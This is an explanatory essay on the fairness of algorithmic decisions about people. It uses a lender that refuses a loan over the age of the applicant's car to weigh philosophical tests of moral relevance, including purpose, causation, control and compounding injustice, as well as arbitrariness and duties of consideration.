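# Should an AI decide about people only on grounds they would recognize as relevant?

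## What does the question ask?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, hire, insure or support. These models use facts about a person to estimate what will happen, such as how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. Much of the argument about the fairness of these decisions concerns two standards, that the estimates should be accurate and that the decisions should not discriminate by race, sex or another protected trait. A decision could meet both standards and still rest on a fact that the decision subject, meaning the person the decision is about, would consider irrelevant. The dispute is over whether such a decision wrongs that person or only annoys them.

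Suppose a lender offers small unsecured loans and uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default from their payment history, income, length of residence and the age of their car. One applicant has never missed a payment, earns a steady wage, has lived at the same address for six years and drives a fourteen-year-old car. Among past borrowers who match this applicant on everything but the car's age, 5% defaulted. Among those with cars more than twelve years old, 9% did. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 6%, so it refuses this applicant, who would have got the loan if the model had ignored the car.

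The figures are illustrative, but the factor is realistic. The Federal Reserve gives "age of automobile" as an example in its commentary on US credit rules.

Suppose the lender's estimates are accurate, so 9 in 100 such borrowers default, though this applicant might not have been one of them. Suppose also that the lender does not discriminate in either of the usual senses. It did not choose the car's age as a cover for race or sex, and the rule has no disparate impact, meaning it does not fall disproportionately on any protected group. It is safer to assume this than to rely on current US enforcement, because the Federal Trade Commission has now joined other federal agencies in dropping disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

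Real lenders would struggle to live up to all this, but if we assume they do, the remaining complaint is roughly "what has my car got to do with it?" The obvious reply from the lender is that people with old cars default more often, defaults cost money, and it would be strange to ignore good evidence.

### Two kinds of relevance

Some vocabulary helps here. A *factor* is a fact about the decision subject that a decision procedure takes into account (machine learning calls it a feature), and the *target* is the outcome that the model predicts, in this case default. A factor has *statistical relevance* if knowing it improves the prediction of the target. For the car's age, given what the lender already knows, that means:

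P(default | history, income, residence, car age) ≠ P(default | history, income, residence)

For this applicant the left side is 9% and the right side is 5%.

A factor has *moral relevance* if it is a proper ground for treating people differently in the decision at hand, so the same factor can be relevant to one decision and not to another. If a loan pays for a car that also serves as security, the car's age affects what the lender can recover after a default, and few applicants would find a question about it odd. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) includes a credit-scoring dataset that records the price of the borrower's car alongside job tenure, down payment and home ownership for 7,440 borrowers, a fifth of whom defaulted. Considering the car's price needs little justification when the loan is for buying that car.

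A fact about a person can have one kind of relevance without the other. The *Introduction* to Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning gives the example of younger defendants, who are statistically more likely to reoffend. Judges are nevertheless reluctant to lengthen their sentences for it, because they see the young as less culpable. Conversely, a college might think that an applicant's financial need should count towards admission even if it doesn't predict grades.

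A strange factor can be a reliable predictor, so better statistics may not remove it. A later chapter of the same textbook, *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (2023), gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The town's only supplier sells small sizes only in red and large sizes only in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster. Colour therefore predicts speed reliably as long as the supplier keeps stocking sneakers this way. Picking the team by colour still looks foolish, and a fast runner with small feet might call it unfair.

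Sneaker colour is a *proxy*, a factor that predicts because it is correlated with something else. The age of a car may be one too. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) classes car ownership and car brand as "asset proxies" that approximate wealth and long-term stability. The paper uses synthetic data on Istanbul residents, so it cannot show that cars predict default among real people, but it does show what a modeller hopes to learn from a car. The lender's model already includes income, so the car must add some other information. Perhaps it tracks savings, or perhaps old cars break down and the repair bills push some borrowers into default, in which case the car is a cause of default as well as a sign of it. The lender doesn't need to know which, because the estimate is equally accurate either way.

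### How the car got into the rule

A lender's model can count an old car against an applicant even if nobody at the lender thought that owners of old cars make bad borrowers. The lender wants to make profitable loans, but that goal is too vague to predict, so staff first choose a target they can measure, such as whether a borrower falls ninety days behind. They then collect records of past borrowers, with whatever facts were on the application form, and run an algorithm that searches for the weights that make the predictions best match what those borrowers did. Factors that don't improve the predictions get weights near zero or drop out. Finally, staff test the model on records they held back and choose a cut-off.

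Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this *predictive optimization*. They write in their *Introduction* that it lets people "defer the question of relevance to the data themselves". Data can show only statistical relevance.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimization by three conditions: the decision-maker uses machine learning, predicts a future outcome, and uses the prediction to make decisions about individuals. The paper compares four ways a college could automate admissions. The college could write a rule by hand, such as a minimum test score plus one extracurricular activity. It could train a model to imitate its past admissions officers. It could rank high schools by how well their pupils are likely to do and admit from the best ones. Or it could predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions.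 Only the last is predictive optimization, and the car-age lender does the same when it predicts default.

In the older way of making a rule, a committee starts with a goal, often a vague one, and its members discuss which facts about applicants should count and how much, drawing on experience, evidence and their sense of what is fair. Somebody would have to propose the age of the car as a factor and defend it to the others. In predictive optimization, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe it, most of the debate is about what to predict. Decision-makers can still remove a factor, but the method doesn't require them to consider whether each one should count.

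That is a point in favour of the committee, but committees have problems too. Wang and colleagues relay an account by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of how officials write welfare rules. In that account, officials pick attributes that seem intuitively relevant, divide them into categories, join them with "and" and "or", and rarely test whether the result serves the purpose. Johnson and Zhang found housing authorities that ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, which is hard to square with the basic aim of housing assistance, and the reasons were difficult to recover afterwards. Setting an explicit target at least makes people state their goal. A factor may also survive discussion because a well-organised group wanted it included.

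This worry predates machine learning. Lenders were already adding up points for applicants' characteristics in the 1970s, and Capon (1978) warned in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* that such systems might be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily against individuals.

### Three readings of "would recognize"

The question asks about grounds that people "would recognize as relevant", and a good deal hangs on the "would".

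On the most literal reading, the test is *actual recognition*, meaning that the person being decided about, as they are now, agrees that the factor is relevant. The applicant with the old car does not agree that "age of automobile" is relevant, so that factor fails. But an applicant with a string of missed payments might just as sincerely deny that payment history is relevant, and then that would fail too. Because the test takes people at their word, it gives each of them a veto. It can also allow too much, since someone who has absorbed a prejudice against their own group may agree that belonging to it is a fair ground for refusal.

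Under *informed recognition*, a factor is relevant if the decision subject would agree that it is once somebody had explained its link to the decision. This excludes disagreement that comes from not knowing how the factor works. Suppose the lender can show that borrowers with old cars tend to default in the month after a large repair bill. Some applicants would then agree that the car is relevant. Others would understand the explanation and accept the 9%, but still think the car a poor reason to turn them down. They accept that it is statistically relevant but deny that it is morally relevant, so for them the car fails on this reading too.

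The test for *reasonable acceptance* is whether a person looking for fair terms with others could accept the factor as a ground, whatever this particular applicant thinks of it. That person has to consider both the refused applicant and the borrowers who would pay higher interest if the lender ignored the car and made more bad loans. The habitual non-payer can no longer veto the factor, and the person with the internalised prejudice no longer settles the matter against themselves by accepting it. The remaining difficulty is to agree on what counts as reasonable and who should decide that.

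The readings also call for different evidence. A survey can show what people actually recognize as relevant, and a survey that explains the factor first gets closer to informed recognition. No survey can establish reasonable acceptance by itself, because a majority can be unreasonable.

### How much would the duty demand?

If lenders do owe people relevant grounds, on one of these readings, the duty could be strict or weak. Under a *strict duty*, the lender may use only relevant factors, however much accuracy it would gain from using others. Under a *weak duty*, the lender should use only relevant factors unless something outweighs the objection to using others. If dropping the car's age would lead to a handful of extra defaults a year, the weak duty probably requires the lender to drop it. If dropping it would make small loans unaffordable for most of the people who now get them, the weak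 duty may allow the lender to keep it. The strict duty requires the lender to drop it in both cases, which could be seen as a strength or a flaw.

A separate choice is whether the duty covers all factors or only the principal ones. For the refused applicant, the car's age is the *operative reason*, the factor that changed the decision. Suppose a second applicant has several recent defaults and a car of the same age, and their estimated risk is 31% with the car counted and 28% without it. This person would have been refused either way. A duty covering all factors would still prohibit counting the car's age in the second case, but a duty covering only principal factors would not.

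The broader duty is manageable when a decision uses four factors. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had access to 137, according to Wang and colleagues. Somebody would have to defend each one that the tool used. The narrower duty is easier to meet, but it would let a lender base a refusal on thirty dubious factors, as long as none was large enough to count as principal.

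### Explaining, justifying and being believed

A lender that names the car's age in its letter explains the refusal without justifying it. Under the commentary that contains the "age of automobile" example, the lender must disclose the factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, and does not have to say how or why it counted.

The two are easy to confuse because people usually want the first for the sake of the second. Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explaining machine-learning systems treats an explanation as a way for those affected to judge whether a decision was justified. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, whose view Stanford Rewired describes in *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms*, thinks an explanation should also justify the reasons it gives. For example, a risk tool classed a defendant named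 Loomis as high-risk. An explanation might cite a criminal record, but a satisfactory one would also have to argue that a criminal record is an appropriate basis for the decision.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives a good explanation of why the missing step so often goes unnoticed. It distinguishes inscrutable models, whose workings nobody can follow, from nonintuitive models, which rely on patterns that make no obvious sense. The lender's model is nonintuitive but not inscrutable, since it has four factors and anyone can see which one led to the rejection. When a lender gives "missed payments" as its reason, readers supply the justification without noticing. Intuition, as Selbst and Barocas put it, acts as an unacknowledged bridge from description to evaluation. When the reason is the car, readers have no such intuition to justify it. Selbst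 and Barocas don't conclude that intuition should have the last word, because people value machine learning partly for finding what intuition misses. They would look at how and why the developers built the model as they did.

The lender has some justification for using the factor, because it predicts default and avoiding defaults is a proper aim for a lender. The central question is whether that is enough. Those who think so will say that a factor is morally relevant to lending if it predicts default, unless discrimination law excludes it. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what else a factor needs.

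*Legitimacy* also has two senses. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide the way it does, and perceived legitimacy if people believe that it has this right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the word in both senses, for the public belief an institution needs to function and for whether using a model is morally justifiable at all. The lender could raise its perceived legitimacy with a warmer letter without changing its rule, or it could have an excellent rule that nobody trusts.

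*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) requires those who advise a decision-maker to convince the people they are dealing with and to seek as wide a range of counterarguments as they can. For a credit model, the people to convince might be the bank's managers, so the model could meet the first requirement before any applicant had heard of it.

Wang and colleagues set a minimum standard for legitimacy without choosing a theory of it: automated systems must deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise. They argue from eight deployed systems that predictive optimization generally falls short of this. The car-age lender is assumed to meet the standard, so their main argument doesn't rule out its refusal. They also ask less of private firms than of governments, particularly when people have alternatives, as a refused borrower does and a defendant facing detention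 before trial does not. Two of the colleagues, Barocas and Narayanan, also co-wrote the textbook, where they give alternatives less weight. When enough is at stake, they suggest, the chance of a better answer elsewhere may do little to lower what people expect from a lender.

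## What makes a fact about someone a relevant reason?

If predicting default is not enough to make a car's age relevant, a critic of the lender has to say what else is needed. Calling the car's age irrelevant may not help the applicant much. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, describes irrelevance as perhaps the most common objection to discrimination, but it uses the term for traits with little or no bearing on what the decision-maker is trying to predict. The car's age does bear on default, so the applicant needs a stricter test of relevance.

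The main proposed tests of relevance are whether the fact suits the purpose of the decision, whether it causes the outcome, whether the person had any control over it, and whether it passes on an earlier injustice. Each test would rule out some accurate predictions, though they would often rule out different ones.

### What the decision is for

Bernard Williams's *The Idea of Equality* (2005, first published in 1962) begins with the weak principle that anyone who treats two people differently should have some general reason for it. This excludes almost nothing, since skin colour could serve as the reason. Williams therefore requires the reason to be relevant, and denies that people can make it relevant just by calling it a matter of principle. Treating black people worse merely because they are black is an assertion of will, much like an emperor executing everyone with three Rs in their name.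 Racists rarely argue this way. They claim that colour goes with stupidity or irresponsibility, traits that might at least be relevant to how a person should be treated.

The lender also appeals to a correlation, although this one is real, and default is something a lender may obviously care about.

Williams thinks the relevant reasons depend on what is being distributed. He calls it a necessary truth that, preventive medicine aside, the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health. Where treatment costs money, rich patients get it and poor patients with the same needs may not, which Williams calls irrational. He accepts that money is a means of obtaining treatment rather than a reason for it, but he still thinks the situation is irrational, because poor patients' ill health is a good reason to treat them and has too little influence on whether they are treated.

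Loans are more like places at a school, where people dispute which qualities should count. Williams thinks such disputes have limits, because a quality can count only if it suits some purpose that the good could sensibly serve. A commercial lender lends money to get it back with interest, so an applicant's ability and willingness to repay are proper grounds, and good evidence about them, such as the fourteen-year-old car, seems acceptable too. If a charity were giving hardship grants, an old car would be a sign of need, and it would be absurd to count it against anyone.

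So the purpose test gives the refused borrower little help with the car, but it can still rule out an accurate model that predicts the wrong thing. Suppose the lender began predicting profit instead of default, and refused people who always pay on time because it made most of its money from late fees. Its predictions might be excellent, but being likely to repay on time would be a strange reason to refuse someone a loan.

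Something similar may have happened in medicine. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses work by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that a healthcare system used to find patients who would benefit from extra care. The developers had it predict healthcare costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The usual account is that the developers picked a bad stand-in for need. The chapter suggests that the healthcare system may instead have really wanted to cut costs. If so, predicting costs suited its goal, and the problem was the goal itself. On Williams's view, illness would be the proper ground for giving extra care whatever the healthcare system wanted.

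In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks why the goal of an activity should bind the person who performs it. He thinks a barber who took up the trade to meet interesting people may favour interesting customers, and one who is saving for tuition may favour those who tip well, though Williams's reasoning presumably implies that barbers should distribute haircuts by need. Nor must gardeners start with the lawns in the worst condition. Nozick sees no reason to hold doctors to a different rule. People's great need for medicine doesn't justify one, he argues, because they also badly need food, and farming has no built-in goal that refers to other people in the way doctoring does. He also imagines "schmoctoring", which is just like doctoring except that its goal is to earn money for the practitioner, and asks why anyone should have to allocate its services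 by need.

Nozick's underlying objection is that Williams considers how to distribute things and ignores where they come from. In his view, doctors own their services, so they may decide who gets them and on what grounds. A lender could say the same of its money. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a set of course notes, defends Williams by pointing out that he never said barbers must cut the hair of whoever needs it, and was writing about what distribution would be rational. That seems right, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what a particular lender owes them.

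Nozick's argument that owning money entitles a lender to choose any ground for lending it would also allow race as a ground, which most lenders wouldn't want. Anyone who accepts the ban on racial discrimination has already agreed that ownership doesn't entitle a lender to use any ground at all.

The political theorist Michael Walzer offers a different way to resist schmoctoring. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he holds that the right way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the people who make and use it. On this view, a doctor can't turn medicine into something else by announcing a new goal, because its meaning comes from a society's history and institutions. In a July 1983 letter in The New York Review of Books, Walzer argued that Americans should distribute medical care more equally because of the value they place on it, and because they had already decided to pay for some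 people's care out of common funds. He did not claim that this holds everywhere, since another society might properly spend its wealth on curing souls.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books that April. He pointed out that Americans also let the middle classes buy far better care than the poor receive, and that this practice is as much a part of medicine's social meaning as the public programmes are. In July he added that one could read the record as favouring need with some lapses, the market with some exceptions, or just the existing compromise. Dworkin thought that choosing among these readings requires a view of justice that doesn't come from the practice itself. The political theorist Brian Barry objected similarly that meanings yield a single right distribution only if the criteria are already built into them.

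Shared meanings seem to have some influence. In *Defending the Medical Sphere*, Trappenburg (2025) argues that Walzer's approach helped preserve the idea of care according to need while markets spread from the 1980s to the early 2000s, although other norms, such as the rule that doctors shouldn't advertise, disappeared. A shared understanding of credit is harder to define. Most people would probably agree that loans should go to those who will repay them, but that doesn't settle whether a car may count as evidence.

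### Red and blue sneakers

Perhaps the problem is that the car is only correlated with default. A good test of this idea is the story of a track coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers, which *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives in two versions.

In the first version, this year's slower runners happen to like red and the faster ones blue. The pattern doesn't hold among other runners, so the rule will fail if the coach applies it next year. Statisticians call this overfitting. Larger samples make it less likely, and testing a rule on records that weren't used to create it usually exposes it. The chapter borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent and those that are arbitrary because no good reason supports them. The coach is consistent but has no good reason for the rule, since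 it doesn't even produce a fast team. The car-age lender's estimates are accurate, so it does not have this problem.

The lender is more like the second version, with the single supplier, where colour tracks shoe size and so picks out faster runners every year.

One remaining objection is that the supplier's habits might not last. If a second shop opens, the rule could start picking slow runners, and the coach may not know enough about the sneaker trade to predict this. This is a good reason to keep checking the rule, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with using colour while there is only one supplier.

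A better objection is that the coach is ignoring superior evidence. Colour is only a crude record of shoe size, so once the coach knows a runner's size it adds nothing:

P(fast | size, colour) = P(fast | size)

Size in turn should matter very little once the coach has timed the runner over the distance, so a coach with a stopwatch has no good reason to consider anyone's shoes. This objection depends on being able to time the runners. It would be much weaker if the coach had to choose a team from photographs.

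The remaining objection is that sneaker colour doesn't make anyone faster. Some people conclude that a factor should count only if it causes the outcome. The legal scholars Pauline Kim and Erika Hanson, whom the chapter quotes, worry that people could be treated arbitrarily if predictions rest on correlations that may not be causal. Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed a related requirement for evidence in court.

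It is hard to state this test so that it gives the right answers. Almost everyone would let a lender consider missed payments. A missed payment last year may contribute a little to a default next year, through late fees, but it is mostly a sign of the finances and habits that lead to default. If a factor must itself be a cause, the lender can't use most of the predictive value of payment history. If we relax the test to allow factors that share a cause with the outcome, it may also allow the sneakers, because body size could plausibly affect both a runner's speed and the colour the shop sells them. People who accept payment history but reject sneakers must be relying on something besides causation. Perhaps the difference is that missing a payment is itself an instance of the behaviour that worries the lender, while wearing red shoes is not an instance of running slowly.

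For the car, the verdict depends on why old cars go with default. If repair bills push borrowers into default, the car is a cause and may stay. If the car only stands in for savings, it fails the strict version of the test. Suppose that 3% of borrowers with savings default and 13% of those without, whatever they drive. Suppose too that a fifth of the borrowers who otherwise match our applicant have no savings, but three-fifths of those with old cars don't. That gives the rates from the original example:

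All matching borrowers: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%

Owners of old cars: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 13% = 9%

In this case, a lender that asked about savings could ignore the car and make better predictions. Two in five of the old-car owners it has been refusing have a 3% risk, which is below its 6% cut-off. The causal test and the lender's own interest both favor using savings instead of the car here.

They give different answers if savings are too expensive to check. The chapter cites Frederick Schauer's view that a decision-maker may stop gathering information when it costs more than it is worth. It replies that people are often willing to volunteer such facts cheaply, but automated systems tend to give them no way to do so. If the lender can't find out about savings, under the strict causal test it must still stop considering the car, and its predictions get worse. A second lender with the same model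 and the same default rates could keep considering the car if repair bills caused its defaults.

### What a person could help

An applicant might instead object to the car because they can't afford another one. Under the control test, people should be judged only on what they chose or could change.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives two reasons for basing decisions on things people can control. One is agency, meaning that people should be able to do something to get a better decision next time. The other is culpability, meaning that people shouldn't suffer for what wasn't their fault. These reasons can conflict. Someone who deliberately stopped paying a debt three years ago is culpable but can't now undo it, while someone who inherited an old car did nothing wrong but might be able to replace it.

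The applicant has little agency over driving a fourteen-year-old car if they can't afford a newer one, which is quite likely for someone who wants a small unsecured loan. The car's age isn't obviously their fault either. Some people drive old cars because they are poor and others because they are careful with money, and it would be perverse to blame the second group for thrift.

Some laws already follow this principle. The chapter describes research by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat on US states that limit how far car insurers may consider "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse, child or parent. A bereavement can leave a family short of money and therefore more likely to claim for a minor accident. These states restrict insurers' use of such events even though the predictions based on them may be sound.

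Few factors are as clearly outside a person's control as a death in the family. Income depends partly on effort and partly on upbringing, health and the local job market. Because causes are mixed in this way, according to the chapter, nobody could apply the principle in full. A lender that could use only what a person fully controls would have almost nothing to use, since even the applicant's perfect payment record depends partly on not having fallen ill, and their six years at one address partly on a landlord who didn't sell.

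Williams follows a similar line of thought to its end in his discussion of equality of opportunity. We first set aside the effects of a bad school, then those of family background, and then perhaps those of genes, if an operation could change them. Eventually everything about a person counts as an accident, and all people are equal because there is nothing left to tell them apart. Williams offers this as a fantasy and has moral objections to such a world. But it shows that the control test needs a stopping point, which we can't derive from the idea of control.

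The test can also miss improper grounds. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that people have some control over their religion, yet it is still wrong to refuse someone a job because of it. So lack of control can't fully explain what makes a ground improper. At most, it seems to be a reason to give a factor less weight, and the reason is stronger the less control the person had.

### Injustice carried forward

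Hellman has also argued against compounding injustice, meaning that a decision-maker should avoid making people worse off because somebody has already wronged them. This is narrower than the control test because it doesn't cover bad luck, such as a hailstorm ruining your car. But if you can't replace your car because your employer illegally withholds your wages, a lender that refuses you for the car's age adds to the harm from that injustice. *Relative notions of fairness* stresses that this objection doesn't depend on accuracy, so a lender might have to discount a factor even if it predicts well.

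Williams uses an example about equality of opportunity that also applies here. A society gives great prestige to its warriors, who need great physical strength. For generations, the warriors came only from a few wealthy families. Reformers open the job to everyone through a fair competition, but the wealthy families still win nearly every place because the poor are too undernourished to be strong. The wealthy might say that they exclude people for being weak, and that it is unfortunate that the poor are also weak.

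The competition passes the purpose and causal tests, since warriors need strength and strength makes them better at the job. It may also be completely accurate. The problem is that the losers are weak because they were poor, at least if their poverty was unjust. Williams thought the eleven-plus, the exam that selected children for grammar schools in England, had a version of this problem because children from higher social classes did better on it.

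However, it isn't clear that the warriors should change their standards. Williams himself complains that society could feed the poor and hasn't. Recruiting malnourished people would do nothing about their malnutrition, and the army might lose a war. Loans raise a smaller version of the same problem. If stolen wages have left an applicant with no savings, the risk of default is real, and a loan they can't repay could leave them worse off than a refusal.

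A lender could also ask why it should pay for an employer's theft. Even Nozick accepts that past injustice calls for rectification, and suggests that it could be serious enough to justify a more extensive state for a time. But he describes the compensation as coming from those who benefited from the wrong, and the lender may not have benefited. A defender of the argument can answer that the lender is only being asked not to add to the victim's loss, rather than to compensate anyone. This answer is reasonable when the lender loses little, but less convincing when discounting the factor means making many loans that fail, since the lender or its other borrowers would then be paying for the employer's wrong.

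The argument is also hard to apply in practice, because a lender that sees a fourteen-year-old car can't tell whether theft, bad luck or thrift explains it. The lender could disregard the car for everybody, which would also help people whom nobody has wronged, or it could ask applicants to document the injustices in their lives, which many would find worse than the question about the car. The employer's theft might also have caused missed payments, so by the same argument, the lender might have to disregard those too, even though most people regard them as the fairest factor to consider.

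### When the tests disagree

A job applicant might pay for a credential that teaches nothing useful. The credential could still predict good work for a while, if organised people are the ones who bother to get it. It passes the control test because the applicant chose to get it, but it fails the causal test because it doesn't make anyone better at the job. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats such cases as gaming, which means changing a factor without changing the outcome it predicts. People can often game a factor that they can easily change, so choosing factors that respect people's agency can make the model less accurate over time.

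A death in the family is the reverse. Nobody chose it, and it really can make an insurance claim more likely.

| Factor | Does it cause the outcome? | Did the person control it? | Does it pass on an injustice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless credential (job) | No | Yes | Not usually |
| Death of a spouse (car insurance) | Yes, through hardship | No | Not usually |
| Missed payments (loan) | Only a little | Partly | Sometimes |
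| Old car, through repair bills (loan) | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Old car, as a sign of low savings (loan) | No | Partly | Sometimes |

Someone has to decide which test matters more in which decision. A lender that required every factor to pass all the tests would have to give up payment history, while one that accepted any factor that passed a single test would have to accept the useless credential.

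Culpability matters a great deal in sentencing, because a sentence expresses blame. A loan refusal needn't, so it is less obvious that a lender should care whose fault it is that an applicant has an old car. Agency seems more important in lending, particularly if every lender in town uses the same factor and the applicant can do nothing about it. The case against using the car is strongest when it merely stands in for savings, which the lender could easily ask about instead, and weakest when repair bills cause the defaults and nothing else predicts them as well.

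But reasonable people will differ on these judgements, and the lender and the applicant have opposite interests in the outcome. The lender could still apply all these tests, weigh the results however it liked and refuse the application without considering whether the applicant could accept the reasoning.

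## Are people owed decisions on grounds they could accept?

Some philosophers think a lender can weigh the evidence carefully and still wrong an applicant by refusing them on a ground it couldn't justify to them. They disagree about why this is wrong. The refusal might be arbitrary, the lender might never have properly considered the applicant, or it might have applied a rule the applicant had good reason to reject. These views imply different duties, not all of which would help the borrower with the old car.

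### The employer who likes purple shoelaces

The simplest argument is about arbitrariness:

1. A decision is arbitrary if no good reason supports the ground it rests on.
2. A decision-maker who arbitrarily denies people something important wrongs them.
3. No good reason supports refusing a small loan because of a car's age.
4. Therefore the lender wrongs the applicant.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman reject the general claim that arbitrary decisions wrong people. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, they imagine a hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. The manager could apply this rule consistently and still have no good reason for it.

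Creel and Hellman ask whose interests a good reason has to serve. If it must serve the public or the applicant, then the lender must already have a duty to look after them. Perhaps it does, but that duty needs an argument, and breaching it would be wrong whether or not the decision was arbitrary. If the reason only has to serve the lender, the applicant is in effect complaining that the lender isn't pursuing its own profits efficiently, and it is hard to see why a lender would owe that to a stranger.

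Creel and Hellman recognise some wrongs in this area. An employer who rejects candidates because of their race wrongs them, but not because the decision is arbitrary, since race can correlate with traits the employer wants. An employer who advertises one set of criteria and then uses another may wrong the candidates who relied on the advertisement. Creel and Hellman also consider the principle of treating like cases alike, but think it leads back to the complaint about arbitrariness. People are alike only relative to some purpose, so a rule that separates two equally good borrowers is a rule that serves the lender's purpose badly.

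Since the car's age does predict default, the car-age lender's decision isn't arbitrary at all in Creel and Hellman's sense.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take a stricter view in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* They think few people would tolerate a lender that decided by flipping a coin. They also think that when the stakes are high enough, even private decision-makers owe some justification out of respect for the people affected. The coin flip is an awkward example because people often regard lotteries as fair. "Some justification" may also be a low standard, since a lender could meet it by saying that it wants to avoid defaults.

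Creel and Hellman become much more worried when a whole market uses the same ground. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly refuses one in five of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten refuse the same good borrower is:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

If ten lenders each wrongly reject one in five good borrowers, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good borrower is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in five. No lender makes more mistakes than before, but a fifth of good borrowers now can't get a loan from any of them.

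This can happen even if the lenders don't buy the same software, because models that different firms train on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Hiring may already be fairly concentrated. Creel and Hellman cite a 2021 report that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening firm, HireVue.

Shutting someone out of most jobs or loans does them serious harm, so it needs a justification, and the shoelace rule has none. A rule that helps firms reach their own goals has some justification, but Creel and Hellman think it may not be enough when the exclusion is this broad. They think the exclusion itself is the wrong, so even a sensible factor could be a problem if every lender used it.

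Their remedy is to make decisions less uniform. Several models are often about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, so a firm could pick one at random for each application. The borrower with the old car would then have a chance whenever the firm picked a model that ignored the car. This would help a great deal if every lender in town had refused them, but it wouldn't give them a relevant reason if the chosen model refused them too.

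### Did anyone consider the applicant?

A lender could choose the best possible rule for its own purposes without giving any thought to the person it refuses. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, a paper that *Philosophical Studies* printed in 2025, think this can be a wrong in itself. They start from the common view that it is worse to decide about loans or parole with an opaque system than with a transparent one. Nobody has given a widely accepted explanation of why. Theirs is that decision-makers owe decision subjects *duties of consideration*, which are both epistemic and practical. Roughly, an epistemic duty concerns what the decision-maker has good grounds to believe, and a practical duty concerns what it does in response. One way to set out the argument is:

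1. Anyone who makes a high-stakes decision about a person owes them due consideration.
2. This requires good grounds for thinking that certain facts about the person are reasons for or against the decision, and a decision that responds to those reasons.
3. People who follow an opaque system often can't tell which facts its output depends on, or whether those facts are good reasons.
4. Therefore following an opaque system sometimes breaches the duty, which counts heavily against using one.

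Rubel, Castro and Pham describe such a case in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*. In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and his mother Carmen wanted him to move into her apartment. The manager of the complex had him screened with CrimSAFE, an automated tool that checks applicants for disqualifying criminal records. It reported that he had one, but not what he was supposed to have done, when, or how the case had ended. He had never been convicted of a crime. The manager refused him without knowing whether the record mattered or whether he was still physically capable of whatever it described.

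The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when a loan officer sees only a risk score. Suppose the officer knows that an applicant is about to sell an old car and take the bus to work. If the model raised the score because of repair bills, the sale should lower it. If the model treated the car as a sign of low savings, the sale should hardly matter. The officer can't tell which is true, so they don't know how much weight to give the score.

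Respect for people's agency may explain why this is a wrong rather than just poor management. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's view that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". That argument applies better to a government agency that cuts off someone's benefits than to a lender that turns someone down, because it would take a further argument to show that the lender coerces anyone.

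Many critics doubt that human decision-makers meet this standard. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, reports the objection that we rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. But a hiring committee can explain a rejection without that knowledge, for example by saying that the candidate's references were weak. The duty of consideration seems to require about that kind of reason from a machine too.

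The objection that accuracy matters more than consideration is harder to answer. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses several philosophers who think a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. Alex London, for instance, points out that doctors often don't know why a treatment works. If doctors choose a less accurate diagnostic system they can explain over a more accurate one they can't, they may miss diseases, and their patients may not think the extra consideration was worth it.

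Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't always lead to accurate decisions. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from an AI that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with AI help, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

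This is a good answer where a person makes the final decision, but the car-age lender could let the model decide. Buijsman also accepts that the argument from outcomes no longer counts against an opaque system if it still produces better outcomes despite all these problems. In experiments, the usual kinds of explanation haven't done much to improve people's decisions, though Buijsman thinks this is because they don't yet give people a real understanding of the system. Buijsman proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system, which can still support them in other ways.

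However, the duty of consideration may not help our applicant much. The four-factor model isn't opaque, so the lender's staff could read the whole application, see that the car's age made the difference, discuss it carefully and conclude that a higher risk of default is a good reason to refuse. They would have met the duty only if the car's age is a good reason, so the applicant still needs an argument that it isn't.

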